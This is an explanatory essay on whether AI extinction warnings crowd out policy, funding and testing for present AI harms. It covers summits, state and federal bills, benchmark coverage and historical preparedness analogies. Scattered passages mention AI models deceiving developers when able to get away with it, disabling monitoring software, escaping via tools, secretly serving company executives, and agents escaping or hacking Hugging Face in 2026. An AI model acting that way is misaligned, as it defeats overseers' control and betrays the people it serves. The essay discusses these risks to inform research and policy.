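Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think a simpler explanation for the growth is that ChatGPT excited investors and frightened other people at the same time. They found no evidence that the fear attracted the money, but nobody has ruled that out. Even if Marcus is right that warnings of doom enrich AI companies, that wouldn't mean the warnings distract from other AI harms.

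AI executives are prominent in policy discussions, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction is the reason. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, though they usually played risks down. Academics and members of civil society signed the extinction statement alongside the AI executives.

This answer misses part of the complaint. Wealth may get an executive a meeting with a minister, but warnings of extinction could also make people in the industry look like the only experts on its dangers. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* describes this happening in September 2026. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only express shock. The article quotes Bender's complaint about whom that month's news coverage treated as experts, and argues that reporters either ignored critics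 or confined them to a sceptics' slot. It gives examples but doesn't count guests or airtime. Editors did publish rebuttals by Ball and Marcus, so critics were not shut out entirely.

Swoboda and colleagues find little sign that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. That same year, whistleblowers at OpenAI alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about risks. If they were right, OpenAI was unlikely to be trying to advertise the dangers of its technology. Two episodes can't establish how companies usually behave, but Big Technology also points out that warnings invite hearings and pauses, which gives companies a reason not to promote them.

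Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. That was good evidence against displacement at the time, but three states have since passed catastrophic-risk laws. The answer now depends on what happened to other AI laws over the same period.

The second premise is the weaker one. All four effects could occur without distraction, because attention to one risk can also increase attention to others. Swoboda and colleagues still accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data may reduce discrimination but seem useless to someone who fears a machine takeover. A regulator with a small staff might have to choose between enforcing such removal and testing models for dangerous abilities.

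Uuk and his co-authors conclude that the Distraction Argument is largely unsupported. Their direct evidence against its conclusion comes mainly from Grunewald, so they don't add a second measurement to his. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Critics can also make their case without any of the four effects, by pointing out that a summit has a fixed number of sessions.

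### When an agenda narrows

At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out, and it is the clearest evidence in his study.

The organisers said they were not minimising misinformation, bias or mass automation, but that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with them. Grunewald and Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, since climate summits also concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss to others. The comparison is imperfect because bias in AI models is an international problem. A few companies sell the same models all over the world, and a biased model is biased in every country that uses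 it.

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, make the strongest case that the agenda was too narrow. They argue that the summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, a parallel effort by seven large economies to agree on AI rules, gave priority to speculative catastrophes and influenced debate well beyond the meetings. They say this created a "visibility gap" between speculative risks and AI's real-world consequences. To help close it, they reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories, grouped by whether they affect individuals, society or the natural world. Many of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination.

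So the organisers had plenty of research on present harms to draw on but gave it little room. The review can't show that concern about extinction was the reason, because Domínguez Hernández and colleagues did not compare these agendas with earlier ones or estimate what governments would otherwise have discussed. Without the alarm about extinction, the British government might never have called a summit. If so, the alarm gained present harms a roundtable and did not deprive them of the other three.

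Talk of extinction might also discredit AI safety as a whole. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that when a single extreme scenario dominates, practical lawmakers may grow wary of anything that sounds like science fiction. She and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found that very few dealt explicitly with extinction. Most concerned engineering problems and cybersecurity, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical remedies. If lawmakers ignore this work because they associate safety with doomsday, the warnings will have reduced attention to present harms. That would be real damage, but it wouldn't count as crowding out, because extinction wouldn't gain the attention those harms lost.

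Britain's AI Safety Institute is a more explicit case of narrowing. The government set it up around the time of the summit, with a remit that included harms to society as well as catastrophes. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

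The institute's new remit left out bias, but it included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also present harms. Ministers were separating crime and national security from fairness, rather than present harms from future ones. They announced the change as part of a plan for economic growth, just after Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Security policy and a wish to attract AI companies explain the change better than fear of extinction does. If anything, that fear had helped to create the institute, whose work briefly included bias.

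The public still wants AI to be regulated. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, 89% of British people want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers, and only 15% think there is enough regulation now. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Yet Britain's AI bill has stalled, the US government has removed obstacles for the industry, and the European Union has delayed and reduced parts of its AI Act. So an agenda can narrow without people becoming less worried. The polls also weaken the idea that lawmakers neglect present harms because worry about extinction has used up the public's concern, since there is plenty of concern and governments are not acting on much of it.

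### Catastrophe laws and present-harm laws

In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to regulate the developers of the largest AI models. A defence of the bill in The Nation (2024) pointed out that it directly addressed more practical disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or economic harm of at least $500 million, even though it had become known as an extinction bill. Several members of Congress objected in writing that it addressed hypothetical existential risks and neglected existing problems such as the displacement of workers. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* that this objection was "bad-faith whataboutism".

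The legislature had more than 50 AI bills before it that year, many of them on the risks raised in the letter, so it had not neglected those problems. The Nation argued that nobody would reject a wildfire bill because it left out floods. The letter used the distraction hypothesis to oppose a catastrophe law but gave no evidence that the law would set back work on present harms.

The New Republic says the letter worked, because Newsom vetoed the bill. But Newsom gave different reasons, saying that the bill could burden California's AI companies and that, by regulating only the biggest models, it overlooked smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. Competition between states and countries for AI companies explains the veto better than any shift of attention to present harms. Newsom then appointed a working group, whose report informed SB 53, the state's later law on advanced AI.

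Bills on catastrophic risk have since had more success. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most powerful models (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315). According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws concern transparency, safety frameworks (companies' plans for managing serious risks) and incident reporting. If legislatures could pass only a fixed amount of AI law, they should have passed fewer other AI laws as they passed these.

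Bills on other AI harms seem to have become more common. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, nearly double the number in 2024. Almost 150 became law. The bills covered deepfakes and biased decision-making systems as well as rogue AI. Such fast growth means that legislators' capacity to introduce bills is not much of a limit, but passing a strong law takes far more of their time. The count also gives a minor rule on deepfakes the same weight as a comprehensive law on discrimination, so it would not show whether laws on deepfakes multiplied while harder ones on hiring or policing stalled.

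Congress has so far passed legislation on present AI harms, while bills on catastrophic risk have remained proposals. The Take It Down Act, signed in 2025, covers intimate images shared without the subject's consent, including AI-made fakes. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* cites it as an example of lawmakers addressing AI harms one technology at a time. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* reports that Democratic bills tend to target individuals who misuse AI, while Republican bills tend to regulate how companies develop and deploy models. If that is right, the balance of federal AI law may depend more on which party controls Congress than on how often people mention extinction.

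The European Union's 2026 revision of the AI Act delayed some protections and added others. It postponed duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned AI-made intimate images and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay is a loss for people whom a biased hiring tool rejects, but economic policy accounts for it without concern about extinction playing a part. The European Commission had proposed the changes as part of a campaign to simplify rules for business, at a time when the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. A legislature distracted by extinction would also have had no reason to add the ban on intimate images, which addresses a harm that is easy to recognise and that hardly anyone defends.

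Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms* repeats the distraction hypothesis in its title, but explains the lack of American legislation in 2026 differently. It says that widespread panic about AI produced few laws because lawmakers feared handicapping American companies and losing ground to China. If so, rules on extinction risk and rules on current harms failed for the same reason. The Trump administration also threatens both kinds of rule through its 2025 AI Action Plan, which promised to remove "onerous regulation", and its efforts to limit conflicting state laws. Since protections against both kinds of risk are weakening together, crowding out is probably not the cause.

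### Bills that companies help to write

The best recent evidence for the critics is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn of 2026. According to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to involve biological weapons, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, so fraud would not count, however much people lost.

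Leaving fraud out of an emergency power doesn't by itself reduce protection against fraud, since other laws can deal with it. The greater danger is *preemption*, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Mother Jones warns that the draft could prevent states from passing stronger rules. If a preemption clause covered all AI regulation, a law about catastrophes could override state protections against discrimination, which would give critics a clear case of displacement. If it covered only the safety of advanced models, it would mainly override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which are themselves laws about catastrophic risk.

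People who want strong rules against catastrophe also attacked the draft. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi objected that it would override important state laws and offer little enforcement in return, though he admitted he had not yet read the full text. He accused Anthropic of putting its business interests ahead of safety. He also quotes Charlie Bullock, who called the bill fairly reasonable but weaker in key respects than the FRONTIER Act, a compromise bill from earlier in the year. Bullock added that there could be a good reason to limit emergency powers, because a president who disliked a particular AI company might abuse them.

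People who fear extinction objected to the draft, which suggests that a company's interest in a single, limited set of national rules explains the draft's narrow scope better than that fear does. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Warnings about extinction may still have helped, since a company known for worrying about catastrophe can more easily present a narrow bill as a responsible one. In that case, it would be hard to separate the effects of the warnings from those of the lobbying.

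Companies lobby in much the same way when extinction isn't the subject. In January 2026, Google and Character.ai, which makes a role-playing chatbot, agreed to settle a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had used the chatbot heavily and died by suicide. That September, NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that technology companies were trying to write states' chatbot safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

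## How are money, researchers and safety tests spread across AI risks?

Focus on one AI risk should be most likely to crowd out others among the small number of people who work on these risks full time, because they can't cover several risks at once as a legislature can. Some people who accept that AI could cause a catastrophe think this has happened, with too many specialists preparing for misalignment and too few for other AI risks.

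Testing that complaint requires knowing how people, money and safety tests are divided among the risks, and where they would have gone if misalignment had attracted less interest. Several recent counts help with the first question, but they don't track people or grants moving from one risk to another.

### Specialists and grants

In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Hilton (2023) estimated that about 400 full-time equivalents were working directly to prevent an existential catastrophe from AI, up from his earlier estimate of 300. His 90% interval was wide, at 200 to 1,000. About three-quarters of the 400 did technical research, but that is only a rough guide to how many worked on misalignment, since technical research also includes work such as training models to refuse questions about nerve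 gas. The estimate is also nearly four years old and predates the news coverage of extinction risk from AI.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* says that a few dozen people at a handful of organisations work on the risk that AI lets a small group take control, with even fewer working on it full time. This figure is based on who 80,000 Hours staff know of, not on a survey. It leaves out the many officials, lawyers and campaigners who work on concentrated power in general. A competition lawyer who blocks a merger between two AI companies, for example, might do more about the risk than several of the people counted.

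Specialists in power concentration are probably much scarcer than specialists in misalignment, even though the two figures don't give a reliable ratio. They come from different dates, and Hilton's 400 may include some people who worked on power concentration.

Grants and papers are harder to sort by risk. The Ford Foundation grants that Grunewald traced went to groups working on present harms, so they aren't evidence of how funders of catastrophe research divide their budgets. Kasirzadeh and Gyevnar counted papers that dealt explicitly with extinction, but someone who writes about making models follow instructions may well fear a machine takeover without mentioning it. Much research on preventing misalignment also appears in preprints and company reports, which a search of peer-reviewed work would miss.

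### What federal documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 American federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including both proposed and enacted laws. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had classified the documents by whether they left out each of 24 risks, mentioned it briefly, or described specific measures against it.

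*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on the same 24 risks. In late 2025 the experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, both as things stood and if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to prevent it. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

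| Risk | Federal documents mentioning it | Documents with specific measures | Chance of catastrophe as things stood | Chance with practical efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 | 48 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 38 | 10 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 251 | 41 | 16.6% | 7% |

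The experts thought power centralisation nearly as likely to cause a catastrophe as weapons and cyberattacks, and the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. Yet five times as many documents mention weapons and cyberattacks as mention power centralisation, and only one document in the collection has specific measures against power centralisation. Concern about it extended beyond a few specialists, as 23.5% of all the experts put it among the three risks that concerned them most, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

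Hung and colleagues warn that thin coverage doesn't prove a risk is badly governed. Their collection mostly leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about it, so it wouldn't count competition law, election law or the constitution, even though all three limit concentrated power. The definition of power centralisation that the experts used also included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, not only a takeover by a small group. The $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe is low enough that a financial crisis could count as well as a pandemic.

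Misalignment probably didn't push power centralisation out of these documents, since only 38 of them mention misalignment. Present harms appear more often than either, with 160 documents mentioning fraud and 87 mentioning discrimination. Hung and colleagues suggest instead that officials write most readily about risks that fit an existing area of regulation, such as privacy or computer security. Questions about who should hold power or share in AI's benefits are harder to agree on. But the collection ends in January 2026, so it can't show whether the escapes by AI agents in summer 2026 made misalignment more prominent in Washington.

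### What the safety tests cover

AI companies measure their models with *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked how well popular benchmarks match the European Union's Code of Practice, which turns the AI Act's requirements into commitments for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The code names four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and loss of control. It doesn't name power concentration. While a developer can test whether a model knows how to make a nerve agent, no test of the model can reveal how its owner plans to use the model.

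Prandi and colleagues collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. Human experts labeled 597 of them by the abilities and tendencies each one tested, and the AI model that agreed best with the experts labeled the rest. The researchers then decided which abilities and tendencies contributed to each systemic risk. The last column of the table counts only questions about the abilities most central to each risk.

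| Systemic risk | Share of all questions | Questions on the central abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN weapons | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN knowledge and reasoning |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber abilities |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 0 on evading oversight, self-replication or automating AI research |

The 88.2% share overstates how much developers test for manipulation, because most of it consists of questions about hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and bias, which Prandi and colleagues counted as components of manipulation. Many of these questions come from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on 57 subjects, where any wrong answer to a factual question can count as a hallucination, even though getting a history date wrong isn't manipulation. Without the indirect questions, manipulation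 accounts for about 0.3% of the total, and all four systemic risks have very little coverage.

Even the 0.4% for loss of control overstates how much that risk is tested. It represents 844 questions, of which 813 concern misalignment. Most of those 813 ask about ethical theories from philosophy exams, and a model that answers them correctly could still disable the software that monitors it.

Prandi and colleagues' count doesn't establish their claim that the dominance of hallucination, bias and reliability "crowds out" the evaluation of other risks. MMLU's designers wanted to measure general knowledge, and there is no reason to think they would otherwise have written tests for cyberattacks. The bias questions are a better candidate for crowding out, because their designers set out to measure a harm. But 96% of those questions come from BBQ, a specialised benchmark that draws on social science,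 and a social scientist who studies stereotypes is unlikely to design a test for self-replication.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks that developers commonly reported using, plus one newer exam. The six they analysed don't include a test from SecureBio, a biosecurity group, although it is on their list of reported tests and both OpenAI and Anthropic had used it. They also left out confidential tests by outside organisations such as METR and Apollo, which make up much of the testing for loss of control. Counting questions also favours risks that can be tested with exam questions. Testing whether an agent would copy itself to another computer requires a realistic environment in which it could try, and a month's work on that environment might add one item to the total.

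A larger review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), points to the same bias towards whatever is easy to test. It sorted 210 safety benchmarks by how well researchers already understood the risk, so its results don't show how the benchmarks divide by topic. In 170 of them, designers tested for known problems using methods fixed beforehand, such as a set list of prompts meant to provoke biased answers. Another 33 searched for new examples of problems researchers already expected, and only two looked for dangers nobody had anticipated. Just 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less severe harms, so a tally of tests may count an insult the same as instructions for a weapon.

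Tests for AI agents have become more common since *Bench-2-CoP*, which included none and is therefore a poor guide to testing in 2026. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) divides the risks from agents into ten categories, and rates existing coverage as high for unsafe tool use and moderate for direct misuse. Some of these tests would probably be relevant to loss of control, since an agent would need to use tools to escape.

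### The case that alignment gets too much effort

Misalignment ranks near the bottom of both the document count and the benchmark count. Claims that it dominates must therefore be about specialists, and perhaps about what they tell the public. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) makes the most developed claim of this kind. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI that outperforms humans at virtually any intellectual task.

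Nielsen thinks the danger of superintelligence comes from the power it would confer, regardless of who or what uses it. Deep scientific knowledge helps people both heal and kill. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to modern medicine and to nuclear weapons. A superintelligent AI would speed up all kinds of discovery, and might find what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill most of humanity. If such a recipe exists, an AI that obeys a doomsday cult is as dangerous as one that no human controls.

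Developers can train a model to refuse the cult's request, but Nielsen doubts that this will keep working, because armies and open-source groups will want models with fewer restrictions and removing restrictions is cheap. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

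According to Nielsen, the emphasis on rogue AI has done harm in two ways. People who find rogue machines implausible have dismissed existential risk altogether, although they might have taken an engineered virus seriously. People who accept the risk have gone into alignment research, which makes AI products more attractive and so speeds up the arrival of superintelligence. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s, and it has successfully aligned many models. It also made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped start the current AI race.

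Nielsen calls alignment "market-supplied safety", because companies will pay for models that behave well. As the companies grow, they spend more on alignment, and outsiders begin to mistake its dominance for importance. Stopping dangerous technologies from spreading earns little money, so that work gets too few resources. He suggests asking whether one's work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens governance and defences elsewhere, and he thinks the second is nearly always the better contribution.

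Little of this is evidence of crowding out. If alignment research speeds up AI, it makes other risks worse without taking anyone away from work on them. The point about markets even counts against crowding out of funding. If a company stopped paying for alignment research that improves its products, it probably wouldn't give the money to a campaign for controls on gene synthesis. Nielsen's argument is stronger for researchers. Someone who went into alignment to prevent extinction might well have worked on biosecurity instead, and he complains that many chose alignment because it was interesting, well paid and seemed tractable. He doesn't estimate how many would have chosen differently.

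A second argument is that risks would remain even if alignment research succeeded completely and every AI system did exactly what its controllers wanted. Companies and countries would still be racing, and one that feared losing might release a system before applying the safeguards. Whoever controlled the best systems could dominate everyone else. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed as workers and taxpayers, so even a promised universal basic income would depend on the goodwill of whoever promised it.

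80,000 Hours describes how AI systems' obedience could help a small group take over. Someone planning a coup today has to persuade soldiers to join, and some will refuse, but an army of AI systems trained to obey one official wouldn't. A company might also build models that seem to work normally for a government but secretly serve the company's executives.

How much risk would remain if alignment were solved depends partly on what "alignment" means. If an aligned system does what its controllers intend, solving alignment would not stop a controller who wants a dictatorship. If it acts in the interests of humanity as a whole, it would refuse to help him, but somebody would have to decide what those interests are and persuade the most powerful developer to build that system. Racing between developers may also be a smaller problem than it looks, because a developer that believed an unaligned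 system would kill its own staff would have a strong reason to apply a working solution. A developer that thought the danger was slight would not have that reason.

### The case for concentrating on misalignment

Someone can accept all of this and still think misalignment deserves more researchers than the other risks. 80,000 Hours ranks takeover by power-seeking AI as the most pressing problem, even though it also wants more work on power concentration. Its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* acknowledges that the evidence so far is "far from definitive".

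One reason for the emphasis is the difficulty of controlling a system more capable than the people supervising it. Police forces, public-health agencies and competition authorities already have tools against misuse and concentrated power, although AI may overwhelm those tools. Governments could also use existing methods to adopt some defences against engineered viruses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Researchers working on control have no comparable experience to draw on, and may need years of basic work before they have anything to apply.

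The other reason is incentives, which the two sides disagree about. Nielsen says the market supplies alignment. It does reward the kind that customers notice, such as a chatbot not insulting them, but customers can't see whether a model would deceive its developers once it became capable enough to get away with it. A company could therefore neglect that problem for years without losing a sale. More generally, Saeri and colleagues say that a developer that slows down to make its systems safer loses ground itself, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 even though OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

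Incentives may also do more to prevent power concentration than misalignment. 80,000 Hours points out that almost everyone has an interest in preventing power concentration, including most people who are powerful now and could lose out to a rival, whereas a company that cuts corners on safety may hope to gain. Incentives aren't a reliable protection, though. 80,000 Hours adds that fast progress or deliberate concealment could prevent people from seeing what was happening, and that someone already in authority could remove the safeguards.

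The experts' estimates don't suggest that misalignment is unusually hard to reduce. They estimated that practical efforts would cut its chance of causing a catastrophe from about 17% to 9%, or by nearly half. For power centralisation, the chance would fall from 18% to 11%, or by about two-fifths. But Saeri and colleagues caution that these falls may reflect how large each risk seemed to begin with as well as how easily people can reduce it. They left "practical efforts" vague, so experts may have imagined different policies. They also asked only about the years to 2030, so the answers would be of little use to someone who expects the hardest part of alignment to come with more capable systems in the 2030s.

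The reply is strongest against Nielsen's claim that the market will take care of alignment, but it applies only to misalignment that customers can't detect. It gives funders a much stronger reason to pay for research on hidden deception, which companies would otherwise neglect, than for research that makes a chatbot more helpful, even if researchers call both alignment.

### From an uneven division to crowding out

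Dividing effort evenly among AI risks would make no more sense than dividing it evenly among diseases. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, as advising organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. By that rule, power centralisation would warrant about as much effort as weapons and cyberattacks if the catastrophes were about equally bad, because the two risks have nearly equal probabilities.

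Allocating money by expected harm alone, however, would give the most to a huge risk that nobody knows how to reduce. Some work also costs more. Ten lawyers might draft a good rule against secret loyalties in military AI, while a reliable test for deception might take 300 researchers and a great deal of computing power. Giving each problem 155 people would leave the test unfinished and put far more people on the rule than it needs. A funder needs to know what the next dollar would achieve on each problem, and none of these counts measure that.

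Having few people working on a risk isn't always a reason to recruit more. 80,000 Hours counts only a few dozen people working on power concentration, yet it advises most of its readers to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. The field is so new that nobody knows what works, and 80,000 Hours fears that badly executed plans could backfire. More people might help in a few years, once those already in the field have found useful work for them.

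If alignment draws even a few people away from a small field, that field could end up much smaller. Suppose 100 people take up alignment research, of whom 90 would otherwise have worked on search engines or advertising and 10 would have joined a field of 40 people working on power concentration. That field is then a fifth smaller than it would have been, with 40 people instead of 50. A count of specialists would show 100 more people in alignment and no change in power concentration, so the loss would not appear in it.

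Career histories could provide some of the missing evidence by showing whether alignment researchers left biosecurity or governance, or came from outside AI safety. Training programmes could ask applicants for their second choice before telling them whether they had a place. The sudden arrival of a large donor would be more informative. If a new alignment fund raised salaries and biosecurity groups then struggled to fill posts, while similar groups that recruited from other professions did not, crowding out would be a good explanation. If both kinds of group struggled, something else would probably be the cause. For grants, researchers could compare a funder's shortlists from before and after it took up misalignment, including the applications it turned down.

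Even when a researcher is recorded as moving from one field to another, the first field might not lose their work. 80,000 Hours recommends alignment audits, which look for hidden aims in an AI system, as a defence against people who train AI to serve their own interests. An auditor who moves from power concentration to misalignment might therefore keep using the same methods on the same models. A biosecurity researcher who leaves to study deception in language models is harder to replace.

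## What happened when governments prepared mainly for one threat?

Nobody has tracked money or people moving between AI risks, but auditors have examined how the United States divided its spending on other dangers. In two cases, officials spent most of a budget on one kind of threat and then faced another. After the attacks of September 2001, most federal grants for emergency workers went to preparing for terrorism, and in August 2005 Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast. Before COVID-19, officials running the national medical stockpile bought mostly anthrax and smallpox supplies, and in March 2020 they ran short of masks. Only parts of each case are good evidence that focusing on one threat crowded out preparation for others.

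### Terrorism grants before Hurricane Katrina

In the four years after the September 11 attacks, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) awarded state and local governments $11.3 billion to prepare police, firefighters, ambulance crews and other first responders, mainly for terrorism. The figure comes from *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

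GAO separated grants that focused on terrorism from *all-hazards* grants, which pay for preparing for any large emergency, whether natural, accidental or deliberate.

| Fiscal year | Terrorism grants | All-hazards grants | All-hazards share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $130 million | $103 million | 44% |
| 2004 | $2,925 million | $1,000 million | 25% |
| 2005 | $2,385 million | $960 million | 29% |
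| 2006 (proposed) | $2,640 million | $720 million | 21% |

Congress passed the 2001 budget before the attacks. By 2005, the all-hazards share had fallen by a third, but all-hazards grants had grown more than ninefold, so alarm about terrorism may have increased funding for ordinary emergencies. Most of that money went to fire departments. The 2006 proposal looks more like crowding out, because total spending would have stayed almost the same while terrorism grants gained $255 million and all-hazards grants lost $240 million. But this was only the administration's request, which Congress could change.

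Many first responders disliked the emphasis on terrorism. GAO's staff interviewed 69 departments in ten states. Of the 39 that answered a question about DHS's training, exercises and grants, 31 disagreed that these focused on all hazards. More than half of the 69 wanted more freedom to spend grants on the emergencies they were most likely to face. Officials in ten departments said a hurricane, flood or wildfire was much more likely than an attack with weapons of mass destruction. One official worried about equipment "rotting on the shelf".

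Most of what responders needed for a terrorist attack was also useful in other disasters. DHS had listed 36 capabilities the country should have, and GAO found that 30 of them applied to both. When a hijacked plane hit the Pentagon, for example, responders had to manage a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and a crowd. Of the six capabilities specific to terrorism, five were for preventing attacks and one for protecting critical infrastructure.

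Given this overlap, terrorism grants could also have prepared towns for hurricanes, as long as departments could buy equipment suitable for both. DHS officials said the rules had always allowed such purchases. If so, some departments may have neglected other disasters because they misunderstood the rules. The count of 30 doesn't show how much of the money served both purposes, since running shelters and detecting chemical weapons each count as one capability, regardless of cost.

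### What Katrina can and cannot show

The complaints predated Hurricane Katrina, which made landfall less than three weeks after GAO released its report on 10 August 2005. In September, Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* suggested that the federal response to the hurricane could have been predicted from the interviews. It also said that people would debate for years whether DHS's policies had helped or hindered first responders.

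That caution is justified. GAO interviewed nobody in Louisiana or Mississippi and didn't choose departments at random, so its results don't show how well prepared the Gulf Coast was. Much of the flooding in New Orleans came from failures of levees and floodwalls, which grants to first responders didn't fund. To show that the emphasis on terrorism made the response worse, researchers would need to compare similar towns that had received different grants before similar storms. Without that comparison, the evidence shows that federal priorities differed from those of many local responders, but not that different grants would have saved lives.

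DHS officials said they emphasized terrorism because natural disasters needed less new planning, since responders already had long experience of them, along with seasonal patterns and insurance data. Of the 15 emergencies that the government used to work out what responders needed, 12 were terrorist attacks. Officials chose them by their consequences because the probability of an attack was so uncertain. This was a reasonable way to look for gaps, and 12 of the departments GAO interviewed said they were least prepared for dangers that included radiological and biological attacks. But a list of gaps doesn't show which to fill first, so GAO wanted DHS to consider how likely each emergency was and how much each remedy would achieve.

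DHS officials were not free to move the money. Congress had specified that the three largest grant programmes were for terrorism, and a presidential directive required the department to give terrorism special emphasis. These mandates weaken the case as evidence that DHS misjudged the risks. The case better shows how a surge of concern can become a rule that officials must still follow after circumstances change.

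### The stockpile before COVID-19

Congress set up the Strategic National Stockpile in the late 1990s to hold medicines and vaccines for chemical or biological attacks. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, lawmakers expanded it to cover other public health emergencies. The Department of Health and Human Services decides what to buy.

HHS committed nearly $5 billion in routine funding, which excludes emergency COVID money, to stockpile purchases in fiscal years 2015 to 2021, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022). About three-quarters went to anthrax and smallpox, according to Kuiken and Gottron's report to Congress, *The Strategic National Stockpile* (2023). These figures reflect routine priorities better than what the stockpile held in March 2020, because they include more than a year of purchases made after the pandemic began. They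 also leave out $6.1 billion of COVID relief money, most of which HHS spent on ventilators and protective equipment. HHS committed that money over two years, and it exceeded the routine total for all threats over the full seven years.

*The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that staff shipped about 90% of the stockpile's supplies that were useful against COVID-19 between 11 and 24 March 2020, including 12 million N95 masks. States and cities wanted millions more items than the stockpile had. Some hospitals resorted to buying protective equipment from paint stores and beauty salons.

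Part of the shortage resulted directly from how HHS had divided its money. The 2009 flu pandemic had used up much of the stockpile's protective equipment, and Kuiken and Gottron found that HHS repeatedly bought other supplies instead of replacing it. This is better evidence of crowding out than the terrorism grants, because HHS had to buy masks and other supplies from the same limited budget.

Yet the anthrax and smallpox money could not all have gone to masks. Some of it was in Project BioShield, a separate fund Congress had created for drugs and vaccines without a commercial market, and masks have a commercial market. Between 2015 and 2021, Congress gave BioShield about $4.2 billion and the stockpile itself $4.3 billion. Kuiken and Gottron also think demand would probably have exceeded supply even if HHS had restocked masks to their earlier level, because the stockpile was not designed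 to supply the whole country for months.

The Inspector General found other causes of the shortage that had little to do with anthrax. Most protective equipment came from foreign factories, and hospitals kept few spares because they relied on frequent deliveries. HHS also failed to complete the stockpile's annual reviews for several years before the pandemic. But according to GAO, those reviews would have guided purchases only from fiscal year 2020, so their absence explains little of the shortage in March 2020.

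### Was anthrax the wrong priority?

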